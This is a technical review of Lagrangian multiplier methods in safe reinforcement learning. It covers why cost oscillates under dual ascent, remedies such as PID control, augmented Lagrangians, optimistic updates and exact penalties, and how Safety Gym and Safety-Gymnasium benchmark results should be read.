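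The simple model explains the effect of the multiplier's learning rate less well. On another task with the same robot, Stooke and colleagues found that raising this rate made the cost oscillations faster and smaller, until they disappeared. The oscillator equation predicts faster oscillations, but in the one-parameter example above, a higher rate increased the overshoot.

This is likely because the robot keeps learning, and each new skill pushes cost up again, as happened when Achiam and colleagues' robot learned to run. Raising the multiplier's learning rate acts like stiffening a spring, which then moves less under the same push. In the one-parameter model with little damping, a sudden push causes a cost swing proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so quadrupling the learning rate halves the swing. If such pushes matter more than the initial gap, cost will be steadiest with the highest learning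 rate.

But steady cost came with lower reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the button task, the multiplier's share of the total weight, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. The final reward was lower than at a rate of 0.001, presumably because the robot learned almost nothing about reward whenever that share was close to 1. The oscillation had moved from cost to the multiplier, so a plot of cost alone would not show it.

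Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training that various algorithms spent above the cost limit in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. PPO with the ordinary multiplier update spent 68% of training above the limit on a task where a car pushes a box, and 81% on one where a racing car drives to a goal. Swings centred on the limit would give about 50%, so these figures probably also include a slow initial descent from high cost.

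Repeated runs differed a lot. The 68% average has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. With TRPO in place of PPO, the figure for the racing task is 64% in one of the paper's comparisons and 87% in another. A single run may therefore give a misleading impression of how much a method oscillates.

Averaging several runs can also mislead, because one run may be above the limit while another is below it. If the runs swing equally far but at random phases, the average of five would typically swing less than half as far as each run. Stooke and colleagues plotted individual runs for the button task, which makes the oscillations easy to see.

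### Safety during training and the choice of checkpoint

Low-cost episodes do not undo earlier collisions. Suppose cost swings smoothly between 0 and 50 around a limit of 25. The average cost is 25, but the policy is over the limit half the time, and the excess averages about 8 per episode over all of training. In a run of 35,000 episodes, that adds up to roughly 280,000 units of cost above the limit. Stooke and colleagues use a measure that sums only the excesses, so periods below the limit cannot cancel them.

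If training stops at an arbitrary moment in this cycle, the final policy has an even chance of being over the limit. Its cost is also unlikely to be close to the limit, because a smooth oscillation spends most of its time near its extremes. Only about 6% of checkpoints would have a cost between 22.5 and 27.5, while half would have a cost below 7.3 or above 42.7.

An engineer can do better by saving many checkpoints and measuring the cost of each. If the policy changes gradually, its cost crosses the limit twice in every cycle. In the two-action example, such a policy saved at either crossing would be the right one. With thousands of parameters, a policy at the limit may still earn less reward than another with the same cost, so the engineer must also compare rewards.

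Selecting among many checkpoints also risks choosing one that exceeds the cost limit. With 20 test episodes and a standard deviation of 30 in cost per episode, a policy whose true mean cost is 30 would appear to meet a limit of 25 about 23% of the time. Policies with higher costs also tend to earn more reward, so picking the passing checkpoint with the highest reward favours those that passed by luck. The engineer should therefore measure the chosen policy again on new episodes before relying on it.

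## Which changes make the multiplier steadier?

PID control steadies training by changing how the multiplier updates. Augmented Lagrangians and regularisation instead change the policy's objective, and optimistic methods change how both the multiplier and the policy update. An exact penalty doesn't require adjusting a multiplier. Outside groups have tested PID control and exact penalties, but for most of the other methods the only comparisons come from the people who proposed them.

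### PID control

The multiplier in dual ascent is a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues added two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool for keeping machines at a set point. Let $e_k$ be the measured cost minus the limit at iteration $k$. The multiplier is then

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, e_k - e_{k-1})\bigr), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + e_k)$$

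The designer chooses the three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is ordinary dual ascent with learning rate $K_I$.

The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. If cost is 100 and the limit is 25, a $K_P$ of 0.1 immediately adds 7.5 to the multiplier. The integral term is still needed to hold the multiplier at its correct value when cost is at the limit, because the proportional term is zero there. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even below the limit, but is zero when cost falls, so it doesn't slow down a recovery.

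The proportional term supplies the damping that dual ascent lacks. With it, the earlier oscillator equation becomes

$$\ddot{x} + \bigl(A + K_P \nabla g \nabla g^\top\bigr)\dot{x} + K_I\, g \nabla g = 0$$

The new term is never negative, and it resists any movement that changes cost. In the two-action example, the equation becomes $\ddot{p} + K_P\,\dot{p} + K_I(p - 0.2) = 0$, so the oscillations die out instead of lasting forever.

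In the earlier one-parameter example, cost started 10 above the limit and, at $\alpha = 0.04$, fell to 1.6 below it before turning back. With $K_I = 0.04$ and $K_P = 0.2$, the multiplier starts at 2, which is its correct value, and cost falls to the limit without crossing it. (These gains happen to suit the example perfectly. With $K_I = 1$, a $K_P$ of 1.8 still leaves an overshoot of 0.8, though that is much better than the 7.3 without it.)

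If derivative control responds to falls in cost as well as rises, the two-action equation becomes $(1 + K_D)\,\ddot{p} + K_I(p - 0.2) = 0$. This equation describes a heavier weight on the same spring, which swings more slowly but never stops. The extra weight does help against sudden changes, such as the jump in cost when a robot learns to run.

Stooke and colleagues tested PID control on four Safety Gym tasks, with cost limits from 25 to 200 and robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They tried proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1 with a wide range of integral gains $K_I$, and averaged four runs per setting. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total cost above the limit during training as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated. On one of the four-legged robot's tasks, the proportional term also achieved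 combinations of high reward and low violation that dual ascent did not reach at any learning rate they tried.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button-pressing task. In another experiment, the limit rose from 10 to 35 partway through training, and derivative control made the cost climb more gradually. Most of these results are shown as curves, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

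PID control has three gains to tune and needs some smoothing. Stooke and colleagues averaged the proportional signal over roughly 20 iterations, or about 270,000 steps, which suppresses noise but brings back some of the delay. They tuned the gains by hand and found it easy, but an independent comparison by Spoor and colleagues was less favourable to PID.

PID control does not prevent windup either, because the integral is still a running total. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillations with it. They replaced the total with a weighted average of past excesses, which can never exceed the largest of them. However, this average fades to zero if cost stays at the limit. If the right multiplier is 2 and $K_P + K_I = 0.1$, cost has to settle 20 above the limit to sustain it. (In the paper's pseudocode,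 unlike its equation, the average can only rise.)

### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty with weight $\beta$ to the policy's objective. The policy then trains as if the multiplier were

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

This resembles proportional control, except that the effective multiplier changes as the policy changes, before the next measurement. After the policy has trained, $\lambda$ is set to $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$.

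In the two-action example, the best probability of taking the risk is now $0.2 + (6 - \lambda)/\beta$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 5.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the policy takes the risk 30% of the time instead of always. The multiplier then rises to $5.9 + 0.1 = 6$ and the policy moves to 20%. Both stay there, whereas ordinary dual ascent from the same starting point cycled forever.

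The quadratic penalty adds the same damping term as proportional control, plus a second term that depends on the curvature of the cost. Stooke and colleagues point out that this second term can be negative.

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines PPO with a quadratic penalty that applies only above the limit. In the two-action example, this smooths the policy's response on one side only. At $\lambda = 5.9$ the policy moves to 30%, as before, but at $\lambda = 6.1$ it never takes the risk.

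The paper's training loss also differs from the theory. It squares only the predicted change in cost, leaving out the current excess over the limit. The predicted change is zero at the start of each update, so the quadratic term has zero gradient there, even if the policy is far over the limit.

A second version, PPO-EAL-m, adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to each multiplier update. Ding and colleagues call this term momentum, but it is equivalent to a proportional term because the changes in cost add up to the cost itself. I think this term may explain more of the method's steadiness than the quadratic penalty, because the default quadratic weight is small. With quadratic weights up to 20 times the default, a walking robot also stayed within the limits, but with larger weights it exceeded some of them.

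Ding and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks. They report that PPO-Lagrangian met the limits on all four, and its reward was within 2% of PPO-EAL-m's on three. On the fourth, a robot arm task, PPO-EAL-m's reward was 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 18.7. But PPO with no constraint reached only 18.5 on that task, so something other than the multiplier probably limited both PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The clearest evidence for the proportional term comes from five repeated runs on the walking robot. Several runs without the term exceeded the torque limit, while the average with it met all the limits.

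The convergence theorem in *PPO-EAL* assumes that the idealised training process can end up only at stationary points that meet the limits. This assumption rules out cycles, so the theorem can't be evidence that the method prevents them.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, which gives each state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$. Ordinary gradient ascent on the network's parameters does not move each state's multiplier by the intended amount. The method therefore trains the network to match a target for each state, $\max(0, \lambda(s) + \beta F(s))$, where $F(s)$ is the expected future cost from that state. The weight $\beta$ grows by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5.

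Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, using soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data, in place of PPO. The method's training curves were steadier than those of an ordinary multiplier network. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method also reduced the oscillations, but often lowered reward. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but went back to gradient ascent on the network, the oscillations increased, so the penalty alone does not account for the improvement.

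The multipliers provably converge, and any limit of the policies is optimal, if reward is concave and cost convex in the policy and the policy's training problem is solved exactly at every iteration. Neural network policies generally meet neither condition.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is what the next gradient would be if it changed again by the same amount, so the update responds to that change in advance.

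In the two-action example, 63 simultaneous ordinary updates with a step size of 0.1 increased the distance from the solution by 37%. The same number of optimistic updates with the same step size reduced it by about 27%.

In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) prove that the last iterate converges if both the policy and the multiplier use optimistic updates. They also show that using optimistic updates for only one of them is not always enough. This is inconvenient because an engineer would rather change only the multiplier's update and keep a standard algorithm for the policy.

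The optimistic multiplier update is in fact proportional-integral control with equal gains:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\, e_k + \eta_\lambda\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\bigr)$$

In the two-action example with simultaneous updates, if only the multiplier uses optimistic updates, its proportional term almost exactly cancels the growth of the swings, so they stay about the same size. A proportional gain larger than the integral gain would make them die out, so the negative result doesn't show that PID control of the multiplier alone can't work.

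The convergence proof treats the policy as a table of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, which makes the problem convex. The problem is not convex in a neural network's parameters, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory for that case. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update (a linear rate) for a related optimistic method that updates policies directly.

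For their experiments with neural networks, Moskovitz and colleagues chose five robot tasks on which standard agents oscillate. In one, a walking robot had to keep its height below a limit. The standard method usually produced a robot that either lay on the ground or walked normally and exceeded the limit, while the optimistic agent learned to walk on its knees.

Averaged over eight runs per method, optimistic updates had the highest final score on all five tasks. The score is the reward minus a weighted penalty for violations. The comparison included PID control and a fixed multiplier set to the average value the standard method learned. Since the tasks were chosen for their oscillations, the results are weak evidence of how much the method would help on a typical task.

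Optimistic updates need extra memory and computation. Each batch contains different states and actions, so subtracting a stored gradient from the previous batch would mix changes in the policy with changes in the data. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous critic and evaluates both critics on the same batch. A simpler version that used stored gradients worked nearly as well in a problem with two states but performed much worse on the robot tasks.

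### Regularisation and state augmentation

Dual ascent cycles in the two-action example because every policy ties at a multiplier of 6. Regularisation breaks the tie by rewarding the policy for randomness, usually with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. The best probability of taking the risk then changes smoothly with the multiplier:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6-\lambda)/\tau}}$$

When $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda \approx 6.69$, the only optimal policy takes the risk 20% of the time. With a learning rate of 1, dual ascent now settles at this multiplier, closing about a third of the remaining gap each round.

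Proofs about regularised methods usually also add a quadratic term in the multiplier, $\tau\lambda^2/2$. This steadies the multiplier, but the cost settles above the limit by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and a multiplier near 6, the cost would be about 0.26 instead of 0.2. Lowering $\tau$ reduces this excess but also weakens the damping.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* also proves convergence for a regularised method, but at a slower rate than for its optimistic method. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends this kind of proof for regularised methods to any number of constraints, provided the algorithm can compute the exact value of every policy it tries, which a learned critic can't do.

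State augmentation lets the multiplier keep cycling and makes use of the cycle. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the multiplier as an extra input, train it for a range of multipliers, and keep running dual ascent during deployment. In the two-action example, the policy learns to take the risky action when the multiplier is below 6 and the safe action when it is above 6. Dual ascent then produces the five-round cycle described earlier, which meets the limit on average and earns the best possible average reward.

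But the deployed system has to keep measuring cost, and it still switches between extremes. This switching may be acceptable for a robot dividing its time between two regions, but not if a single risky episode could be disastrous.

A related method, Sauté RL, includes the remaining cost budget in the policy's input. Yu and colleagues report that its average cost was within the limit on all five robot tasks, but in only 7 of 18 settings on HASARD, a benchmark of tasks seen through a first-person camera.

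### Structural dual adaptation

Structural dual adaptation, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, calculates a new multiplier from each batch without keeping a running total. Between zero and a cap of 10, the multiplier solves

$$\lambda = k\,\bigl(c + m(\lambda) - d\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the batch's average cost and $k$ is a gain, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.1. The other term, $m(\lambda)$, is an average cost weighted toward episodes with high penalised reward. The policy is likely to imitate these episodes, so the multiplier can rise before average cost reaches the limit. The right-hand side falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, and a simple search finds it in 15 steps.

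If every episode has the same cost $c$, then $m = c$, and for a limit of 25 the multiplier is $0.1 \times (2c - 25)$. It is positive when the cost is above 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. The multiplier doesn't depend on a running total, so it isn't subject to integral windup.

This also means cost settles at the limit only if the optimal multiplier is 2.5. If it is 1, cost settles at 17.5, and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. If it is 4, cost settles at 32.5, above the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that the method can find the exact optimum only if the gain matches the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

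On two simulated robots, the new method exceeded the cost limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant, it was over the limit in 6.7% of training updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. On Walker2d, the figures were 13.0% and 41.7%. But the new method's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's. The method therefore makes cost steadier by making the multiplier less steady, and cost is what matters for safety.

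On HASARD, structural dual adaptation met the cost limit in all 18 settings and earned the most reward of the methods that did so. Yu and colleagues ran their own method five times but used archived results for the others, with three runs each. In one setting, their method earned 19.5, while PPO with no constraint earned 9.7. A better multiplier can't fully explain earning twice the reward of unconstrained PPO, although avoiding costly behaviour may have helped the agent explore.

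The archived results are also some independent evidence for PID control, since Yu and colleagues did not propose it. PID control achieved higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings, and its average cost never exceeded the limit by more than 5%.

### Exact penalties

A fixed penalty can find the right policy in the two-action example if it applies only to cost above the limit. With penalty weight $\kappa$, the objective is

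$$4 + 6p - \kappa \max(0,\ p - 0.2)$$

When $p$ is below 0.2, raising it adds 6 per unit. Above 0.2, raising it adds $6 - \kappa$ per unit, which is negative for every $\kappa$ above 6. The best policy therefore takes the risk exactly 20% of the time, whether $\kappa$ is 7 or 700. The designer needs only an upper bound on the right multiplier, and $\kappa$ can't oscillate because it is fixed.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build P3O on this idea. Each update applies the penalty to the new policy's cost, estimated with PPO's clipped objective. They state as a theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the right multiplier. Strictly, $\kappa$ must be larger than the multiplier, since at $\kappa = 6$ every $p$ from 0.2 to 1 gives the same value.

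The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit maximises the Lagrangian, which can fail if the problem isn't convex. In the earlier example of minimising $\cos x$, suppose $\sin x$ must stay below 0.5. The multiplier at the solution is about 0.58, but $\kappa = 1$ still leads to the worst possible violation. The exact penalty works only once $\kappa$ exceeds about 1.73. That is still better than an ordinary fixed penalty, which fails on this problem at every weight.

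The drawback of an exact penalty is that its gradient changes abruptly at the limit. With a step size of 0.01 and $\kappa = 7$, gradient steps in the two-action example raise $p$ by 0.06 below the limit and lower it by 0.01 above, so $p$ stays between 0.19 and 0.26. With $\kappa = 100$, a single step from 0.24 would lower $p$ by 0.94, so $p$ is cut off at zero. It then climbs back over four steps and falls again. The best policy is the same for both weights, but the larger weight makes that policy much harder to reach. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error from using the old policy's states grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

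Noise in the measured cost blurs the kink, because it sometimes switches the penalty on when the true cost is below the limit and off when it is above. If $\kappa$ is four times the right multiplier, the cost settles where the penalty is on in about a quarter of batches. With a standard error of 6.7 in the measured cost, as in an earlier example, that point is about 4.5 below the limit. A larger $\kappa$ would make the policy even more cautious.

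P3O standardises the advantages so that one weight can work across tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a four-legged robot ran in a circle under a cost limit of 50. P3O earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 190 at a cost of 28, further below the limit than necessary. On a task where a robot gathers apples and avoids bombs under a cost limit of 0.5, P3O earned 4.6 at a cost of 0.51 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 3.5 at 0.48.

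Later projects still had to tune the weight. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a humanoid robot with P3O and has a separate weight to tune for each constraint. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on P3O's penalty and changes the weight on a linear schedule during training.

P3O's results are less consistent in other groups' experiments. On the robot arm, Ding and colleagues found that P3O kept violations at less than a tenth of the permitted rate and earned slightly less reward than PPO-EAL. In the HASARD results that Yu and colleagues use, P3O met the limit in 10 of 18 settings. Its largest violation was an average cost of 429 when the limit was 50, probably because $\kappa$ was too small for that task. PID control, whose multiplier could keep rising, had an average cost of 49.6 in the same setting.

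## What do the safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show?

On the standard benchmarks, PPO-Lagrangian with ordinary dual ascent has stayed within its cost limit more often than CPO. The evidence on PID control is mixed. But rankings change with the cost limit, the software and the random seed, so small differences in the published tables mean little.

### Tasks and scoring

Most of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot moves to a series of goals, presses whichever button is highlighted, or pushes a box to a target. Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves in a plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs.

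The robot has to avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, moving objects called gremlins, and circles on the floor that mark dangerous areas. Level 1 tasks have some of these and level 2 tasks have many more. The layout changes at random before every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

Safety-Gymnasium also has velocity tasks. A walking or swimming robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but incurs a cost whenever its speed exceeds a threshold.

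The benchmarks score each policy on its average reward and average cost per episode, both undiscounted. A navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. The usual cost limit of 25 therefore allows unsafe contact in an average of 2.5% of steps. Ray and colleagues chose this limit for their experiments, although Safety Gym lets designers choose their own. Later benchmarks kept it, which makes their results easier to compare.

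A cost limit of 25 is much stricter on some tasks than on others. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 48 when the Point robot drove to goals on level 1, so meeting the limit requires cutting the cost by about half. For a running humanoid, PPO's cost was 960, and the same limit requires a 97% cut.

Ray and colleagues rank every policy that exceeds the cost limit below every policy that meets it. With a limit of 25, for example, a robot that finishes the task at a cost of 26 ranks below one that never moves.

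### Safety Gym and the case against CPO

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and "training cost" is the average cost per step over the whole run.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
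| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

On a task where PPO has a cost of 125, CPO's violation score would correspond to a cost of about 84, and PPO-Lagrangian's to about 28. CPO earned over three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but mostly by exceeding the cost limit.

This contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO had kept cost close to the limit. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the difference. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's updates, and infer that the new tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. Their experiments also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that had given CPO a safety margin on most of the 2017 tasks.

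The Lagrangian methods also have approximation errors but still came close to the limit. This is expected, because their multiplier carries over between updates and can correct for repeated prediction errors, which CPO's multiplier can't do.

The Lagrangian methods were safer, but they often failed at the task as a result. On the six tasks with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was 0.0 on the same scale and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and reach goals with this robot, so the constraint prevented the Lagrangian methods from learning. CPO earned a reward of 0.55, but its violation score was 1.07, slightly worse than that of an algorithm with no cost constraint.

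Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results don't represent the best each can do.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

By 2023, the software behind Safety Gym was out of date. Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the suite on a maintained physics simulator, added robots and tasks, and released the SafePO library with 16 algorithms. Their results for single robots include 20 level 1 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, all with a limit of 25. The final policies exceeded the limit on this many of them:

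| Algorithm | Navigation (of 20) | Velocity (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| PPO with PID control | 11 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |

CPO again exceeded the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian on the navigation tasks, though usually by less than in Safety Gym. For example, its cost was 27.4 when the Point robot drove to goals. CPO met every limit on the velocity tasks. These tasks have no random layout, which probably makes the effect of a policy change on cost easier to predict.

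Many of these results are too close to tell apart, because each average comes from only a few seeds, with ten evaluations per seed. A cost of 27 may not really differ from a cost of 25.

CPO compares better with PPO-Lagrangian on training curves than on final costs. Ji and colleagues found that both algorithms oscillated, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the cost limit. PID control reduced the time spent far above it. The method with the steadiest training did not necessarily produce a final policy within the limit.

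PPO-Lagrangian looks best on the velocity tasks, where it cut PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. On the navigation tasks, it met the cost limit 14 times, but in seven of those it earned less than 15% of PPO's reward. With the four-legged robot moving to goals, it would count as a success if only violations were measured, because its cost was zero, but its reward was 2, compared with 43 for PPO.

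The choice of library can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm. Ji and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian from two libraries on the humanoid task. Their own version reached 72% of PPO's reward and OpenAI's original code reached 7%, both within the limit. On the same task, CPO reached 71%, 36% and 5% of PPO's reward with code from three different libraries.

Results for unconstrained algorithms also vary between libraries. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares its library's PPO with two established implementations. On the swimming robot, the average rewards were 113, 38 and 274. Tuning may explain part of the difference. According to OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* page, OmniSafe uses one set of parameters for every task, whereas Stable-Baselines3, one of the other libraries, has separate parameters for each.

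### Return-cost frontiers

Testing a method at a single limit measures only one point on a curve. Spoor and colleagues aimed to measure the whole curve in a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the Point robot and four velocity tasks. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and repeated every setting with 10 random seeds, for 2,000 training runs. Another 480 runs compared ways of setting the multiplier for a given limit.

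Plotting average reward against average cost for the 25 multipliers gives a return-cost frontier, where "return" means an episode's total reward. The frontier estimates how much reward is available at each level of cost, and its slope at each point is the reward given up per unit of cost reduction.

The frontiers have very different shapes. In Circle, where the robot runs around a circle without crossing the walls on either side, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. Tightening the limit from 100 to 50 would therefore reduce reward only a little, while tightening it from 20 to 10 could reduce it a lot. In Button, the slope is roughly the same everywhere. For Hopper, a one-legged running robot, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

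The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier, because the best achievable reward is a concave function of allowed cost. Mixing the policies at the two ends of the curve's flatter stretch would earn more reward than the curve shows between them. The measured frontiers are better read as the results PPO tends to reach with a fixed multiplier, averaged over seeds and smoothed.

The results also depend on the base algorithm. In a smaller test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC and got a less favourable frontier.

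Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits, including at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 20 and 150 for Circle and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper, and none of their 17 recommended limits is 25.

### The winner changes with the limit

The remaining 480 runs compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value, ordinary dual ascent and PID control. Spoor and colleagues took the fixed value from the earlier results, at the point where average cost crossed the limit. This table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets, on the navigation tasks over the last 5% of training.

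| Task | Limit | Tuned fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | dual ascent |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) | none |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | dual ascent |
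| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) | PID |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | dual ascent |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) | PID |

At a limit of 10, dual ascent was best on three of the four tasks. At a limit of 25, PID control was best on three, and no method met the limit on the fourth, Goal. A paper that tested only one of these limits could have reported either method as the clear winner, depending on which limit it used.

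Dual ascent and PID control each won two velocity tasks at a limit of 25. At a limit of 400, dual ascent won two, and PID control and the fixed multiplier won one each. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, dual ascent exceeded the limit four times, and the other two methods exceeded it seven times each.

Some of the reversals are probably noise, because a pass-or-fail rule counts even small differences in cost. On Button at a limit of 25, PID control passed with an average cost of 24.85 and dual ascent failed with 26.73. But the standard error of PID's average is about 2.7, so its true average cost may well be above the limit too. On Push, dual ascent exceeded the limit by 0.35, about half its standard error.

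PID's failure on Goal at a limit of 10 is too large for that explanation, since its cost was almost three times the limit. The likely cause is the controller's settings. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. With these gains, a cost 17.5 above the limit raises the integral term by only 0.00175 per iteration, or about 3 over the whole run. Dual ascent with Adam steps of 0.035 changes the multiplier about 20 times as fast. The proportional term adds another 0.00175, which is far too little to have a damping effect.

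For comparison, SafePO sets the proportional gain for PID control to 0.1 and the integral gain to 0.01. Spoor and colleagues therefore tested a very slow controller, and their results provide little evidence about PID control with a strong proportional term.

The fixed multiplier was tuned using 250 earlier training runs per task, but it still exceeded seven cost limits. In other cases it was far too cautious. On Circle, its cost was 4.8 against a limit of 25. Its cost on Button was also well below the limit of 25, at 14.1, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the smoothing of their curves. With a four-legged running robot, its average reward was −2,602, while both other methods averaged more than 3,300.

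Fixed multipliers also gave less consistent costs at the loosest limit. These are the standard deviations between runs at a limit of 400:

| Robot | Tuned fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 199 | 35 | 45 |
| Walker2d | 319 | 59 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 428 | 191 | 62 |
| Ant | 296 | 163 | 132 |

For HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the cost under the fixed multiplier was larger than the average of 284, so some runs must have had very low costs and others very high ones. This resembles the earlier two-action example, where a tiny difference in the weight determines whether the agent always takes the risk or never does. Adjusting the multiplier can correct each run separately, which seems a better argument for doing so than any difference in average reward.

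### Runs and episodes over the limit

A method's average cost can be within the limit even when many of its runs exceed it. PID control ranked first on Circle at a limit of 25, with an average cost of 23.4 and a standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. If run costs follow a bell curve, about 40% of runs exceeded the limit. With the same standard deviation, the average would need to be about 14 for 95% of runs to stay within the limit. Benchmark tables would be more useful if they listed the share of runs that exceeded the limit.

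Even ten runs may be too few for a reliable comparison. Tetteh and Fleming trained two independent sets of agents with effectively the same settings on a driving simulator. The share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the sets.

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still exceed the limit in many episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a Lagrangian version of SAC to drive the Car robot to goals. Its average cost over five runs of 1,000 test episodes each was 19.2, below the limit of 25. However, 29% of episodes exceeded the limit, and those episodes had an average cost of 48.

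Their own method limits the expected amount by which an episode's cost exceeds 25. This cut the share of episodes over the limit to 9%, but reward fell from 36.7 to 33.3. The ordinary Lagrangian version would have ranked higher under the standard scoring rule.

### Cost during training

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost per step over all of training alongside the final policy's scores. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark papers nevertheless compare only the final policy's reward and cost.

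Ray and colleagues acknowledge that wildly oscillating costs can have the same average as steady ones. Benchmarks should therefore report a second measure with the average, such as the share of training spent over the cost limit.

Plots can also understate the worst episodes. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two other methods by the distribution of episode costs during training, and uses the largest violation as one sign of oscillation. Before plotting, it removes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 990 episodes had a cost of 20 and ten had a cost of 500, the ten would be about ten standard deviations from the mean. Such a filter would delete all of them, and the plot would show a constant cost of 20.

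### Weak baselines

Some reported gains come from a better base algorithm and have little to do with the constraint. In Safety-Gymnasium's results for Point on Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 67% more reward than unconstrained PPO. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so PPO's policy must have been far from optimal. When a paper divides every reward by PPO's, a weak PPO result inflates every other algorithm's score.

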